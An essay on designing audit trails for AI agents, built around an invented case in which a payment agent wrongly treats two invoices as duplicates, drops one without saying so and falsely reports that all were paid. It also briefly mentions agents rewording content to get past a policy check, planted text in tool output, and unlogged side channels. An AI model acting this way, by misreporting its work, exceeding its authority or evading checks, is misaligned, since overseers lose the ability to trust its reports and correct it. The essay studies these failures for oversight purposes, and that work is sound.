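# Audit trails for AI agents: recording actions, assumptions, uncertainty and responsibility

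## What an agent audit trail is for

An audit trail is a record that lets someone who was not there work out later what happened, who authorised it and whether the record itself can be trusted. Bookkeepers and banks kept such records long before computers. Researchers now ask what an audit trail should contain when an AI agent does the work. An agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can call tools (a payment system, a mail server, a database) and change things outside the conversation. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents already delete files, send messages, issue payments and call third-party code. When one of these actions goes wrong, somebody has to reconstruct what happened, often from little evidence.

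Developers can build agents that automatically keep detailed records of their own activity. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests that this arguably makes an agent's actions more legible than a human agent's. But the paper still considers visibility into agents limited, partly because they work at a speed and scale that ordinary monitoring cannot keep up with.

### An unpaid invoice

In an invented example, an accounts manager asks an agent to pay the firm's overdue invoices. Two are from the same supplier, each for €4,800. The agent assumes that they are duplicates, puts the probability at 90%, and drops one from the payment list. It sends the manager a summary with the number of payments and the total, and the manager approves. The agent then hands the list to a second agent, which has access to the bank and makes the transfers. The first agent tells the manager that it has paid all overdue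 invoices. Three weeks later, the supplier complains that the firm never paid one of the two invoices, which were for separate deliveries.

Several kinds of record may survive from that run. Each model runs inside a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, executes its tool calls and stores its memory. (*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "scaffolding" for much the same thing.) The harness can record events as they occur, producing a trace, which is a time-ordered record of one run's messages, tool calls and results. The closing message to the manager is a work report, the agent's account of what it did and achieved. Here the work report is wrong, and nothing in it would have alerted the manager.

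An audit trail is a trace plus the authorisations, versions and protections that let an outsider reconstruct and judge the run. For the invoices, it would include the exact text the manager approved, the version of the model and of its instructions in force that day, the identity the second agent used to reach the bank, and a safeguard against later editing. Auditors of company accounts have long treated what people report differently from what can be inspected. Azarang (2026) points out in *From Traceability to Justifiability* that auditing standards rank inquiry (asking those involved) as weak evidence, which an auditor should combine with inspection or with redoing the work. A work report is a form of inquiry evidence, so by this standard an auditor should not rely on it alone, and the trace provides something to inspect.

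The reviewer, meaning the person or model that reads the record in order to accept, reject or investigate the work, arrives with roughly these questions:

- What happened? Which transfers went out, for which invoices, and which invoice got none?
- In what context? Did the agent look up the delivery notes first? Did an earlier attempt fail?
- On what assumptions? The agent treated an equal amount from the same supplier as proof of a duplicate.
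- How surely? It put the figure at 90%, and the firm may or may not have decided that 90% was enough to act on.
- On whose authority? The manager approved a total, which is not obviously the same as approving the omission of an invoice.
- Can anyone trust the record? Three weeks passed between the payment run and the complaint, long enough for someone to change or delete an entry.

### From the Domesday Book to the agent log

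Accountability began with bookkeeping, which is also the subject of this case. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Mark Bovens retells this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, then gives accountability a narrow modern definition as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

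Bovens argues that transparency alone is not accountability, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular forum scrutinising it. Similarly, a firm that stores every trace its agents produce is not accountable if nobody has the job of reading the traces and nobody has to answer for what is in them.

Computers also make it hard to say who the actor is. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in 1996, and Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, revisit them. The first is "many hands", where many people contribute to an outcome and so none of them is blamed. Developers can also dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people can blame the computer as though it were a moral actor, and firms can own software without being liable for it. All four could arise over the unpaid invoice. The manager, the developers of two agents,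 the model's developer and the bank all contributed to the payment run, and it would be easy to tell the supplier that "the AI thought it was a duplicate". A good record helps with the first barrier and makes it harder to blame the computer. It does little about liability, which is a matter for contracts and courts.

Computer scientists took up the record-keeping side under the name of traceability. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) surveyed AI principles and policy documents from around the world. According to the paper, tracing a system requires establishing how it worked and also how and why its makers created it, then connecting those records to the aims of whoever governs it. The paper compared these requirements with the tools available to practitioners and found gaps.

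Meanwhile, machine-learning researchers had begun to document their models. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, structured documents that accompany and describe a model. In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues set out a process for companies to audit their own systems during development. Nian and colleagues say this process fully maps who is responsible for what, but note that it is aimed at the period before a system is in use.

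A model card has a similar limit. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes such documents as snapshots, which staff often compile by hand from internal notes at release. A card for the payment agent's model might accurately report how well the model matches documents on a test set, but it would contain nothing about these two invoices or who approved the payment list.

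### What debugging logs leave out

Developers' logs come closer because they describe particular runs. But developers keep them to find software faults. In the invoice case, every tool call succeeded, so an engineer searching the log for errors would find none.

Ojewale and colleagues write that the tools machine-learning teams use to track their work record code versions, datasets and test scores, but often leave out who approved a change, under what conditions and why. They give the example of an imagined bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's compliance team needs to know which model version was live, which prompt templates it used, how far the rollout had gone and who had signed it off. The answers are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

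Monitoring tools built for agents record the steps of a run better, but Nian and colleagues argue that a dashboard can record prompts and tool names while omitting approval events and the caller's identity, and may not protect its entries from alteration. Dashboards also often omit retries, fallbacks and hand-overs between agents.

A less visible gap is that an audit trail may not identify which version of the agent acted. An agent's behaviour depends on the model, its instructions, its tools and their configuration, and any of these can change while the program code stays the same. Azarang read the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software and AI systems and found none whose default record identifies that whole combination by a fingerprint that changes whenever the content does. On 16 of the 27 platforms for serving models and agents, the default was a version number behind a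 pointer that someone can later redirect. The paper also describes a release in which the identity field was empty in all fourteen records offered as evidence, and none of the pipeline's checks flagged it.

This is a preprint by one independent researcher. Azarang expects ordinary fingerprints of the code to be enough where the parts of an agent cannot change separately from its code. The preprint grades what documentation states about default settings, so it cannot show what firms record after they turn on more features. Defaults still matter a good deal, because a firm that learns of the problem from the supplier's letter cannot go back and record which instructions the agent was running three weeks earlier.

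### Records made for agents

Chan and colleagues apply these concerns to agents already in use. They define visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used, and they assess three ways of getting it. Agent identifiers show other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring flags problems as they happen. Activity logs keep some of the agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation.

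Real-time monitoring would probably have missed the unpaid invoice. It catches only what someone can recognise as a problem at that moment, which is why Chan and colleagues recommend it for breaches of clear rules, and a missing payment breaks no obvious rule. A log would have been more useful. Both the company that runs an agent and the provider of a tool, here the bank, can keep one. But the bank's log would show only the transfers it received, so only the log on the agent's side could show that there had been another invoice on the list.

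A more detailed log is more useful, but it costs more to keep and analyse. It is also more intrusive, because once agents do much of a person's work, a log of their actions is close to a record of that person. Chan and colleagues suggest scaling the detail to the risk of the activity, but they leave open how much logging should be compulsory.

Ojewale and colleagues went beyond logs and proposed an audit trail, a chronological record designed to reveal tampering. It records approvals, waivers and formal statements of compliance as events alongside the technical ones, so it would have put the manager's approval in the same sequence as the payments. But most of the events they specify follow the life of a model, from training and fine-tuning through deployment to monitoring. Nian and colleagues criticize the design for having no specific place for an agent's tool calls, its retries or its delegation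 of a task to another agent, and this criticism seems fair.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* separates three ideas that people often confuse. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the use of that evidence. In the invoice case, accountability means that somebody must answer for the missed payment. The system is auditable if the harness kept enough evidence to find out why the payment was missed, and auditing starts when a reviewer opens the record.

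The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. This is close to true by definition, because the paper counts a system as accountable only when an auditor can reach the verdict from the record alone. The claim is weaker if accountability is meant in Bovens's sense. The firm owes the supplier €4,800 whatever its logs contain, and a finance director can reprimand the manager without any evidence. But without a record, no one can be sure that the right person is answering for the right act.

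Nian and colleagues write the verdict that a defensible audit has to deliver as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Each of its five components depends on a separate dimension of auditability.

| Dimension | Slot in the verdict | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | s, the action under audit | The transfers, with payee, amount and invoice number |
| Lifecycle coverage | c, the context in which it occurred | The approval request, any retries, the hand-over to the second agent |
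| Policy checkability | ν, comply or violate | Whether the run kept to the rule that a manager approves payments |
| Responsibility attribution | r, the responsible component or chain | Manager, first agent, second agent, bank service |
| Evidence integrity | σ, the guarantee that protects the record | Whether someone could have altered an entry unnoticed |

An audit trail can record an agent's actions correctly but leave out the context needed to judge them. For example, a log may show that an agent sent an email after a human approved it, but omit that a policy check had blocked the first version and that the agent had reworded it and tried again. An auditor reading this log could not tell whether the agent had followed the policy or evaded it.

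A policy check can show that a run complied with a rule, that it violated the rule, or that the record contains too little information to tell. If a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, it can't be checked, however many events the log holds. Suppose the firm requires managers to see a list of excluded invoices before they approve a payment run. If the harness stores the approval but not the text shown to the manager, reviewers can't use the record of any run to check whether the rule was followed.

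The dimensions also depend on one another. Policy checking needs the actions and their context, and all the other dimensions depend on evidence integrity, since a record that anyone can edit without detection proves little. Hash chains, which link entries cryptographically, are one remedy. Nian and colleagues compared earlier work against the five dimensions and found none that covered them all.

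Assumptions and confidence have no dimension of their own in this scheme. The paper argues that any candidate for a sixth dimension either reduces to one of the five, as timeliness does to policy checking, or is a constraint on the design of audits, as privacy is. It does not test this argument on assumptions or confidence, and the invoice case is some evidence against it. A run could score perfectly if the record held every transfer with its context, the manager approved the payments as the rule requires, the chain of responsibility was complete and the entries were signed. Each transfer would get the verdict "comply", but the supplier would still be short of €4,800 because the agent did not make a payment, and an omission leaves no tool call in the record. A reviewer needs to see the belief that led to the omission, that the two invoices were one, and the 90% confidence attached to it.

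These do not fit well under action recoverability, because the paper's measure of a well-recorded action counts only the fields needed to reconstruct its effect on the outside world, not the agent's grounds for acting. Nian and colleagues note that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an auditor has to infer the dependencies. The omission may be defensible in their framework, which is for deciding compliance and responsibility by machine-checkable rules. It is harder to defend if the reviewer also wants to know why the agent went wrong, or which other payments relied on the same guess. Nian and colleagues offer no formal proof that five dimensions are enough, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system on all five.

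## Capturing what the agent did

A reviewer looking into the unpaid invoice would probably start with the transfers, since the bank can confirm them. The second agent's model decided to pay the €4,800 invoice that stayed on the list, but the harness did everything else, from building the prompt to passing on the bank's reply. Each stage leaves something to record.

In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe a harness as code that moves information between four stores: the model's working context, the session history, any long-term memory, and the outside world. They argue that serious failures tend to happen when information crosses between stores, and that ordinary traces miss these crossings. So they want the harness to record each crossing.

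### One transfer through the harness

The harness first assembles the context, everything the model will read before it answers. Here that includes standing instructions, tool descriptions, and the payment list from the first agent. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness record the source of each piece of text, how far to trust it, and a hash, a short code computed from the text. The harness also has to keep the full text, because a hash can confirm which list the agent received but can't reproduce it. With the text, a reviewer would see that the list contained only one €4,800 invoice, so the mistake happened before the second agent started.

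The model then outputs a request to use a tool, such as "make transfer", with a payee, an amount and an invoice number. Nothing has happened outside the conversation yet. The harness should record this request in full, along with the model's name and generation settings, which Ojewale and colleagues include among the details their hypothetical bank would need.

The next step to record is the permission check. A useful entry contains the rule the harness applied, its decision, and an identifier for the manager's approval. Shah and Kathrotia add the number of times the agent has already used that approval. They cite Xu and colleagues (2026), who studied how one approval can lead to several executions when an agent retries a step or resumes after a crash.

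If the check allows the call, the harness sends it to the bank. The entry should contain the arguments the harness sent, since it may have filled in some of them, such as an account number. The entry should also contain the bank's full reply and the part the harness showed the model. The harness needs to link the reply to the call with an identifier it generates. Otherwise, an attacker can plant text in a tool's output that makes the output appear to come from somewhere else. In a study by Kekatos and colleagues (2026), one planted line usually defeated a simple check on where content came from.

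No call failed in the invoice case, but if the bank's reply had never arrived and the harness had resent the transfer, the log would contain two entries for €4,800 to the same supplier, a few seconds apart. Without invoice numbers or a field marking the second entry as a retry, a reviewer could easily conclude that the firm had paid both invoices.

A record of the transfer might look like this. Most of the fields follow the common format that Shah and Kathrotia propose, and the values are invented.

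| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time, run and step | 10:42:07, run 318, step 5 |
| Type of event | Action (tool call) |
| Acting component | Second agent |
| On whose behalf | First agent, for the accounts manager |
| Model | The exact name that the provider returned |
| Inputs | Hashes of the instructions and the payment list, with links to the full text |
| Tool and arguments | Make transfer: payee, €4,800, invoice 2291 |
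| Permission | Allowed under approval A-17, first use |
| Attempt | 1 |
| Result | Accepted, with the bank's payment reference |
| Previous record | Hash of the entry before this one |

### Where to put the recorder

The simplest option is to instruct the agent to keep its own log. In the invoice case, the first agent might have written "left out invoice 2292 as a duplicate", which is plainer than anything another recorder would have produced. But an agent that wrongly concludes it has paid every invoice will probably log that it has. A model can also misreport what it read or why it acted, which is why Shah and Kathrotia leave the recording to harness code and keep the records where the agent can't change them.

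A second option is to use hooks, which are points where the harness runs extra code before or after an event. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, sketches a recorder that writes one entry before each action, one after it, and one if it fails. Developers write this code once for all tools, so they don't have to remember to add logging to each one. Yu's sample entry has four fields: the time, the session, the name of the action and the phase. The paper's requirements also include the action's parameters and the request that triggered it, but the sample contains neither. If an agent transferred money, an entry in this format would show the transfer but not the recipient or the amount.

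The recorder can also sit in a gateway, a separate service that tool calls have to pass through. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes one for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Each call goes through six checks in a fixed order, including checks on its format, the agent's trust level and the number of calls the agent has made. The gateway records every decision, even if the agent's own harness logs nothing. However, it receives little of the context behind a call. In the invoice case, it would have recorded the transfers but not the conversation in which the manager approved them.

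| Recorder | Good at capturing | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own log | The agent's stated reasons | Whatever the agent forgets or misstates |
| Hooks in the harness | Prompts, tool calls, results and permission requests | Tools and processes that bypass the hooks |
| Gateway outside the agent | Every call that goes through it | The context behind a call, and actions by another route |

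Developers can combine these positions. *ElephantBroker* (2026) puts a hook on tool calls and a proxy between the agent and the model's provider. The proxy scans the model's answers, so it can catch requests for tools that bypass the hook.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) monitors coding agents at a lower level. While a tool runs, it intercepts the tool's network requests and system calls (requests to the operating system, such as to open a file) and links each one to the tool call and model response that led to it. If an agent ran a script that secretly contacted an outside server, a hook might record only that the script ran, whereas AgentBouncer would intercept the connection. It uses this information to allow or deny access, but the same method would also suit recording an audit trail.

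For the invoice case, I would rank hooks in the first agent's harness above the other two, because only they would reliably capture both the full list of invoices and the shorter list that went to the manager. A gateway at the bank would be a useful cross-check. If it recorded a transfer that was missing from the harness log, the firm would know that something had bypassed the hooks.

### Records and interpretation in LEDGER

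Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built LEDGER, a recorder that combines hooks with a transcript, and tested it on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The hooks run when a session starts, when the user submits a prompt, before and after a tool call, when the agent asks for permission, and when it stops. Each time, LEDGER saves the data the hook receives and refreshes its copy of the transcript, if one is available. LEDGER treats the transcript as the source of truth because hooks may not catch every way an agent can use a tool.

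A parser then uses fixed rules to sort the transcript into records, such as messages, tool calls and results, with links back to the original lines. It also records any line of an unfamiliar type, so a reviewer can see where the parsing was incomplete.

A language model builds the next two layers by grouping the records into units of work and the units into phases, such as inspecting data or validating a result. It also links them, for example to show that a test checked a change or that a file supports a claim. These layers are an interpretation, and Kim and colleagues warn that they can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", so their dashboard also shows the underlying records and the model calls that built the graph.

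For the unpaid invoice, the times of the manager's approval and the transfer are parsed records, but a link stating that the approval "supports" the whole payment run would be a model's judgement. That judgement would arguably be bad, because the manager didn't know about the omitted invoice.

In one of their two examples, Kim and colleagues asked Codex to add a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. Codex then looked at how similar functions deal with missing nodes, patched its code and ran a second set of tests. Codex reported a single passing run in its final message, but the graph recorded the two stages separately and showed which test covered which behaviour.

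The two examples illustrate well what the method can do, but they are too few to establish how often the graph is right. Kim and colleagues have not yet measured whether LEDGER produces the same graph when it processes the same session twice.

### Shared formats

The two agents in the invoice case might run on different software. Their logs would then be much easier to join if they used the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names for monitoring data. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover calls to models, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend them to agents.

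OpenTelemetry's conventions for model calls require the type of operation and the provider's name. They have separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, which would help if a provider had switched an existing name to a newer version. But recording the model's instructions, tool definitions, and input and output messages is opt-in, and developers may shorten the messages. This caution is understandable, because the text often contains personal data, but a firm could follow the conventions exactly and keep none of this text.

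The conventions are also still in development, and OpenTelemetry's *gen ai* page now lists the fields as moved to a separate repository. A firm that stores records for years should therefore note which version of the conventions it used.

W3C PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, is better suited to showing what depended on what. It describes entities (such as documents), activities that use or generate them, and agents, which can be people, organisations or software. The payment list would be an entity that the first agent's run generated and the second agent's run used. OpenTelemetry's spans would show the order and duration of the steps, while PROV would let reviewers trace a transfer back to the list and the list back to the invoices.

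To test how much a richer format helps, Shah and Kathrotia generated 240 runs, planted faults in half of them, and compared three kinds of log. Records modelled on OpenTelemetry's spans revealed 23.3% of the faults and raised false alarms on 35% of the normal runs. A log of only the tool calls revealed 16.7% of the faults, and their own format revealed 98.3%, both without false alarms.

I wouldn't put much weight on the size of the gap, because the faults included problems that Shah and Kathrotia's extra fields are meant to capture, such as an approval that the agent reused after a rollback and a user's instruction that disappeared from a summary. The test is better evidence that the fields work as intended than that such faults are common. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that their format still needs testing on live systems.

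### Measuring a log

Nian and colleagues propose metrics for how much of a run its log preserves. As an example, suppose that the bank's reply in the payment run does time out and that all eight steps are relevant to the firm's policies.

| Step | Phase | In the log? | Needed fields in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First agent looks up overdue invoices | Preparation | Yes | 1 of 2 (no results) |
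| 2. First agent asks for approval | Approval | Yes | 1 of 2 (no text of the request) |
| 3. Manager approves | Approval | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 4. First agent hands over the list | Hand-over | No | |
| 5. Second agent pays another supplier | Payment | Yes | 3 of 4 (no invoice number) |
| 6. Second agent pays €4,800, but the reply times out | Payment | Yes | 3 of 4 (no invoice number) |
| 7. Second agent asks the bank what happened | Recovery | No | |
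| 8. Second agent sends the €4,800 again | Recovery | Yes, as an ordinary transfer | 3 of 4 (no invoice number) |

- **Action coverage rate** is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all. Here it is 6/8, or 0.75.
- **Record fidelity** is the average share of needed fields that the log preserves for the actions it covers. Here it is (½ + ½ + 1 + ¾ + ¾ + ¾)/6, or about 0.71.
- **Lifecycle phase coverage** is the share of phases that a reviewer could identify from the log. The hand-over is missing, and the recovery phase looks like another payment, so the figure is 3/5, or 0.6. A companion metric, gap burden, adds up the steps in the missing phases, which gives 3.
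- **Structural policy decidability rate** is the share of machine-checkable rules for which the log settles whether the run complied.

Suppose the firm has four such rules. The first two are that a manager must approve before any transfer and that no single transfer may exceed €10,000. A reviewer can check both because the log has the times and amounts. The reviewer can't check the third rule, about showing managers the excluded invoices, because the log lacks the text of the request. The fourth rule is that no invoice may be paid twice, and the reviewer can't check it because the log has no invoice numbers. The decidability rate is therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

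The log in this example scores fairly well on the first two metrics, but the supplier can't use it to answer either of the questions that matter most to them. That seems a good reason to report the metrics separately instead of averaging them.

Most of these metrics can be calculated only by someone who knows what really happened. The figure of 6/8 depends on knowing about two steps that the log omits. A developer could get this information from a controlled test, or some of it from the bank's records, but a reviewer with only the log could not. Nian and colleagues also note that their phase metric doesn't help a reviewer tell a phase that never happened from one that went unrecorded. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary. They would call a run auditable if it met a threshold on each of the main metrics, but they offer no evidence on where a firm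 should set those thresholds.

### Why one missing field matters

The problem with the fourth rule is an instance of Nian and colleagues' Proposition 1. If checking a rule requires a field that the log doesn't preserve for any step in the run that could supply it, then the rule can't be decided from that log.

A reviewer can decide the rule only if every field in F_π appears somewhere in the log. One of those fields is missing, so the reviewer can't decide the rule.

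If the firm logged only the time, payee and amount of each transfer, it could not check whether it had paid any invoice twice, even with a million transfers on record. Adding the invoice number to each entry would fix this for future runs. The firm could check past runs only if the invoice numbers survived somewhere else, such as in the bank's payment references.

Nian and colleagues say this proposition is "not a deep result", and much of it follows from the definition of a required field. Some rules don't need the same fields every time. Suppose transfers above €10,000 need a second approval. If every transfer in the log is below that amount, a reviewer can see that the run complied even if the log has no field for a second approver, so applying the proposition mechanically would give the wrong answer. The opposite mistake is also possible. A log that has the invoice number for one transfer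 but not for the rest doesn't meet the proposition's condition, yet a reviewer still can't tell from it whether the run complied with a rule that needs those numbers.

Still, the proposition suggests a sensible way to design a log, which is to list the fields that each rule requires. Developers who start with whatever their software already emits could easily overlook something like the text shown to the manager.

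### What recording costs

Firms might hesitate to record all this if it slowed their agents down. Nian and colleagues report results from Aegis, a tool by Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks its arguments against policy, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 14.7 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay would add less than 1% to that time.

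Aegis records the tool's name, the arguments, the output, the time and the decision, and signs the records. It identifies only the session and the component that made the call, not the full chain of people and agents behind it. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

Most of the 8.3 milliseconds probably goes on screening calls and communicating with a separate service. Shah and Kathrotia measured the time taken to write records inside the harness, with only simple checks, and found medians between 0.01 and 0.08 milliseconds. Their records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand of them would need about half a megabyte, plus the full text they point to. Screenshots are much larger, and Shah and Kathrotia estimate that an agent that works from them could generate hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes over a run of that length.

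These figures make it hard to argue that basic recording is too slow, but they all come from the tools' developers. The Aegis calls also ran one after another, so the results don't show how Aegis would perform with hundreds of agents calling at once.

### A scan of six open-source projects

Nian and colleagues also scanned six prominent open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, to see how well existing agents are prepared for audits. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of them rated critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from a model without checking it.

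However, the scan looked for security defects rather than measuring auditability directly. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes the scanner as a program that reads an agent's code and configuration files without running them. It looks for problems such as exposed passwords, excessive permissions, and functions that would execute whatever text a model gave them. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is indirect, but they argue that a system with such defects is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence.

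I think this is plausible for some defects, because an attacker who can run any command through one of an agent's tools may also be able to change the log. But a project with dozens of unsafe tools could still record every call to them in full, and one that passes the scan could record nothing. Nian and colleagues list predicting gaps in auditability from code as an open problem.

It is also unclear how many of the 617 findings are real. On Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark of 42 known vulnerabilities, the scanner found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. It seems to do worse on some real projects. When Nian and colleagues used a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automated triage classified 615 of the 680 raw findings as likely false positives. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a competing tool, also reports many false positives from Agent Audit on the coding agent Aider.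 Nian and colleagues call the scan a "lower bound", but I don't see how it can be one without knowing how many of the 617 findings are genuine.

The scanned projects come from other groups, but the tools are the authors' own. Zhang, Nian and Zhao all co-wrote "Auditable Agents", and Yuan and Zhao also worked on Aegis. Nian and colleagues disclose this and say independent replication would strengthen their case.

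### What recording misses

Recorders miss some actions. An agent might start a program that keeps running after the tool call ends, or reach the internet by a route that nobody monitors. Shah and Kathrotia treat unlogged side channels as an unsolved problem. Lower-level recorders like AgentBouncer capture some of these actions on the machines they run on, but they can't record what happens inside the bank.

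During a long run, an agent can lose instructions it was given. When the context grows too large, many harnesses replace its older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Wang and colleagues (2026), whose results Shah and Kathrotia cite, found that the methods they tested preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average. If the manager had written "ask me before leaving anything out" at the start of a long session, the instruction might have been missing from the context by the time the agent compared the invoices. A log with only the original conversation would then make it look, wrongly, as if the agent had ignored the instruction. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording the list of constraints before and after every compaction, though checking whether a paraphrase has preserved them takes another model call.

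The model's reasoning may be missing too. Some providers return only a summary of it, or nothing at all, and LEDGER can save reasoning summaries only "when present". So even a harness that recorded everything it received might not have captured the moment when the first agent decided that two invoices were the same.

### Why a replay is not a recording

A firm can't reliably fill these gaps by running the agent again with the same inputs, because models usually choose their words partly at random and the second run may go differently. Developers can ask for a fixed seed, the number that starts the random process, but under OpenTelemetry's definition of this field, the same seed only makes the same result "more likely". The provider may also have changed the model in the three weeks since the payment run.

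Even an exact copy of the request may not be enough to explain an agent's decision. Inference servers often store some of their intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them. Zhang and Yang (2026), another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, looked at sessions in which an agent abandoned a line of work and returned to an earlier point. In 25 of 63 cases, calculations left over from the abandoned work changed a later decision, even though the request no longer contained the text of that work. Clearing and rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case.

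Repeating the tool calls would be worse, since replaying the invoice run would send the money again. A firm can avoid this by feeding the recorded replies back to the agent instead of contacting the bank. This works until the agent makes a call it didn't make the first time, because that call has no recorded reply.

Replays are still useful for testing an agent's instructions. If the firm gave the first agent the same two invoices a hundred times and it dropped one of them in forty runs, the firm would have good reason to change the instructions. But if the agent never dropped one in the replays, that wouldn't show that it had paid both the first time.

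## Recording the agent's assumptions

A reviewer who saw that invoice 2292 had disappeared from the payment list would have to guess why, even with a complete trace of the first agent's run. An assumption entry records something the agent took as true without establishing it, and links it to the actions that depend on it. This would remove much of the guesswork.

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an implicit assumption in model-written code as a choice that the code acts on but the prompt doesn't state. At least one alternative must also satisfy the prompt but make the code behave differently. The duplicate invoices fit this definition well. The manager never mentioned duplicates, the agent acted as if the two invoices were one, and paying both would also have satisfied the request. Requiring a real alternative keeps the list of assumptions manageable, because it excludes background beliefs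 that could hardly have been otherwise.

### Five kinds of assumption

An agent paying invoices could make at least five kinds of assumption, and different evidence would settle each one.

| Kind | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What the user meant | "Overdue" means past the date on the invoice, with no grace period | Asking the manager |
| A fact about the environment | The two invoices for €4,800 are the same bill | The delivery notes |
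| A default chosen among alternatives | Pay today and not in Friday's batch | The firm's payment policy, or the manager |
| The reliability of a source | The due dates in the accounts system are current | A statement from the supplier |
| The limits of the agent's authority | Permission to pay invoices includes permission to leave one out | The manager, or a written rule |

The manager can say what "overdue" means but may not know how many deliveries the supplier made. An agent that asked the manager about every uncertainty would waste questions on facts it could look up.

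One action can also depend on several assumptions. When the agent dropped invoice 2292, it assumed that the invoice was a duplicate and that it was allowed to drop duplicates without saying so. Even if the invoice had been a duplicate, the agent might have exceeded its authority.

### An entry for the duplicate invoices

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Invoices 2291 and 2292 are duplicates |
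| Kind | Fact about the environment |
| Basis | Same supplier and same amount. Delivery notes not opened |
| Alternatives rejected | Two deliveries at the same price. A corrected invoice that replaces an earlier one |
| Confidence | 90% |
| Dependent actions | Left 2292 off the payment list. Asked for approval of the lower total. Handed the shorter list to the second agent. Reported that all overdue invoices were paid |
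| Check that would settle it | Compare the delivery note numbers |
| Status | Open |

An assumption's status would later change to confirmed or refuted, and the record would show who changed it and when. The dependent actions have to include omissions as well as tool calls. The basis should link to records in the trace where possible, since an agent may give a reason that had little to do with its decision.

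Several of these fields come from architecture decision records, short documents that software architects have long used to set out a design's rationale, alternatives and consequences. Architects write these by hand for major decisions, whereas Wu uses a model to produce similar records for the many small choices in a piece of code. Wu's format has fields for the statement, rationale, alternatives, affected lines of code, confidence and severity. It has no field for the assumption's status or for a check that would settle it, and these matter more for an agent whose assumptions may stay open for weeks.

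A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, borrows this structure and recommends attaching assumptions to the claims they support. The claim "all overdue invoices are paid" would then link to the entry about duplicates, and the manager could see that the claim was conditional. Dykstra notes that traditional safety cases suit fairly stable systems whose changes people manage. An agent's instructions, tools and evidence can change much faster than anyone could revise a safety case by hand.

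### Finding what depended on a false assumption

If the supplier's letter arrives and an accountant marks the entry as refuted, the harness can follow the entry's links to everything that depended on it, and the firm can decide what to do about each item. It should pay invoice 2292 and correct the report to the manager, but leave the transfer for invoice 2291 in place because it owed that money either way.

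Some of the dependent items may also be assumptions. Suppose the agent had also concluded that this supplier tends to send invoices twice, saved this to its long-term memory, and dropped another of the supplier's invoices a week later. The letter removes some of the evidence for treating the later invoice as a duplicate, but doesn't prove that it was genuine. The harness should therefore mark the later entry for review, not as refuted, and follow its links too.

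Wu tested a version of this procedure on 180 short programs. For each program, Wu took the assumption with the highest severity, replaced it with the first alternative on record, and had GPT-4o rewrite only the linked lines. This changed less code than giving the model the whole program to edit (24% of the text against 31%, by a standard measure of edit distance). But only 83.3% of the revised programs compiled, while all compiled under the other methods. Most of the failures occurred because the change broke other code that depended on it. In one example, a safer way of storing passwords broke code that was linked to a different assumption and relied on the old way. The programs that compiled may still have done the wrong thing, since compiling doesn't show that a program works correctly.

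The links were often wrong as well. Wu's default method matches words in the assumption to parts of the program. On 109 assumptions that two developers had checked, it found approximately the right lines 56.9% of the time, and the best variant, which used a language model, reached 64.2%. An agent's run differs from a short program, but these figures are a reason to record the links when the agent acts instead of reconstructing them afterwards.

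An assumption can also be true at first and become false later. The supplier's bank details might be correct on Monday and out of date by Thursday, so a firm needs some way to notice the change. Dykstra suggests measuring invalidation latency, which is how quickly the system detects that an earlier understanding no longer applies. Dykstra also suggests measuring evidence linkage, which is whether each claim behind an action can be traced to evidence, explicit assumptions and a responsible person.

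An auditor could measure both by deliberately changing something, such as a tool's permissions or the agent's instructions, and checking whether the system flags the claims that depended on it. For the payment agent, the auditor could add a second delivery note to a test copy of the accounts and time how long the entry about duplicates stays open. In the invoice case, the latency was three weeks.

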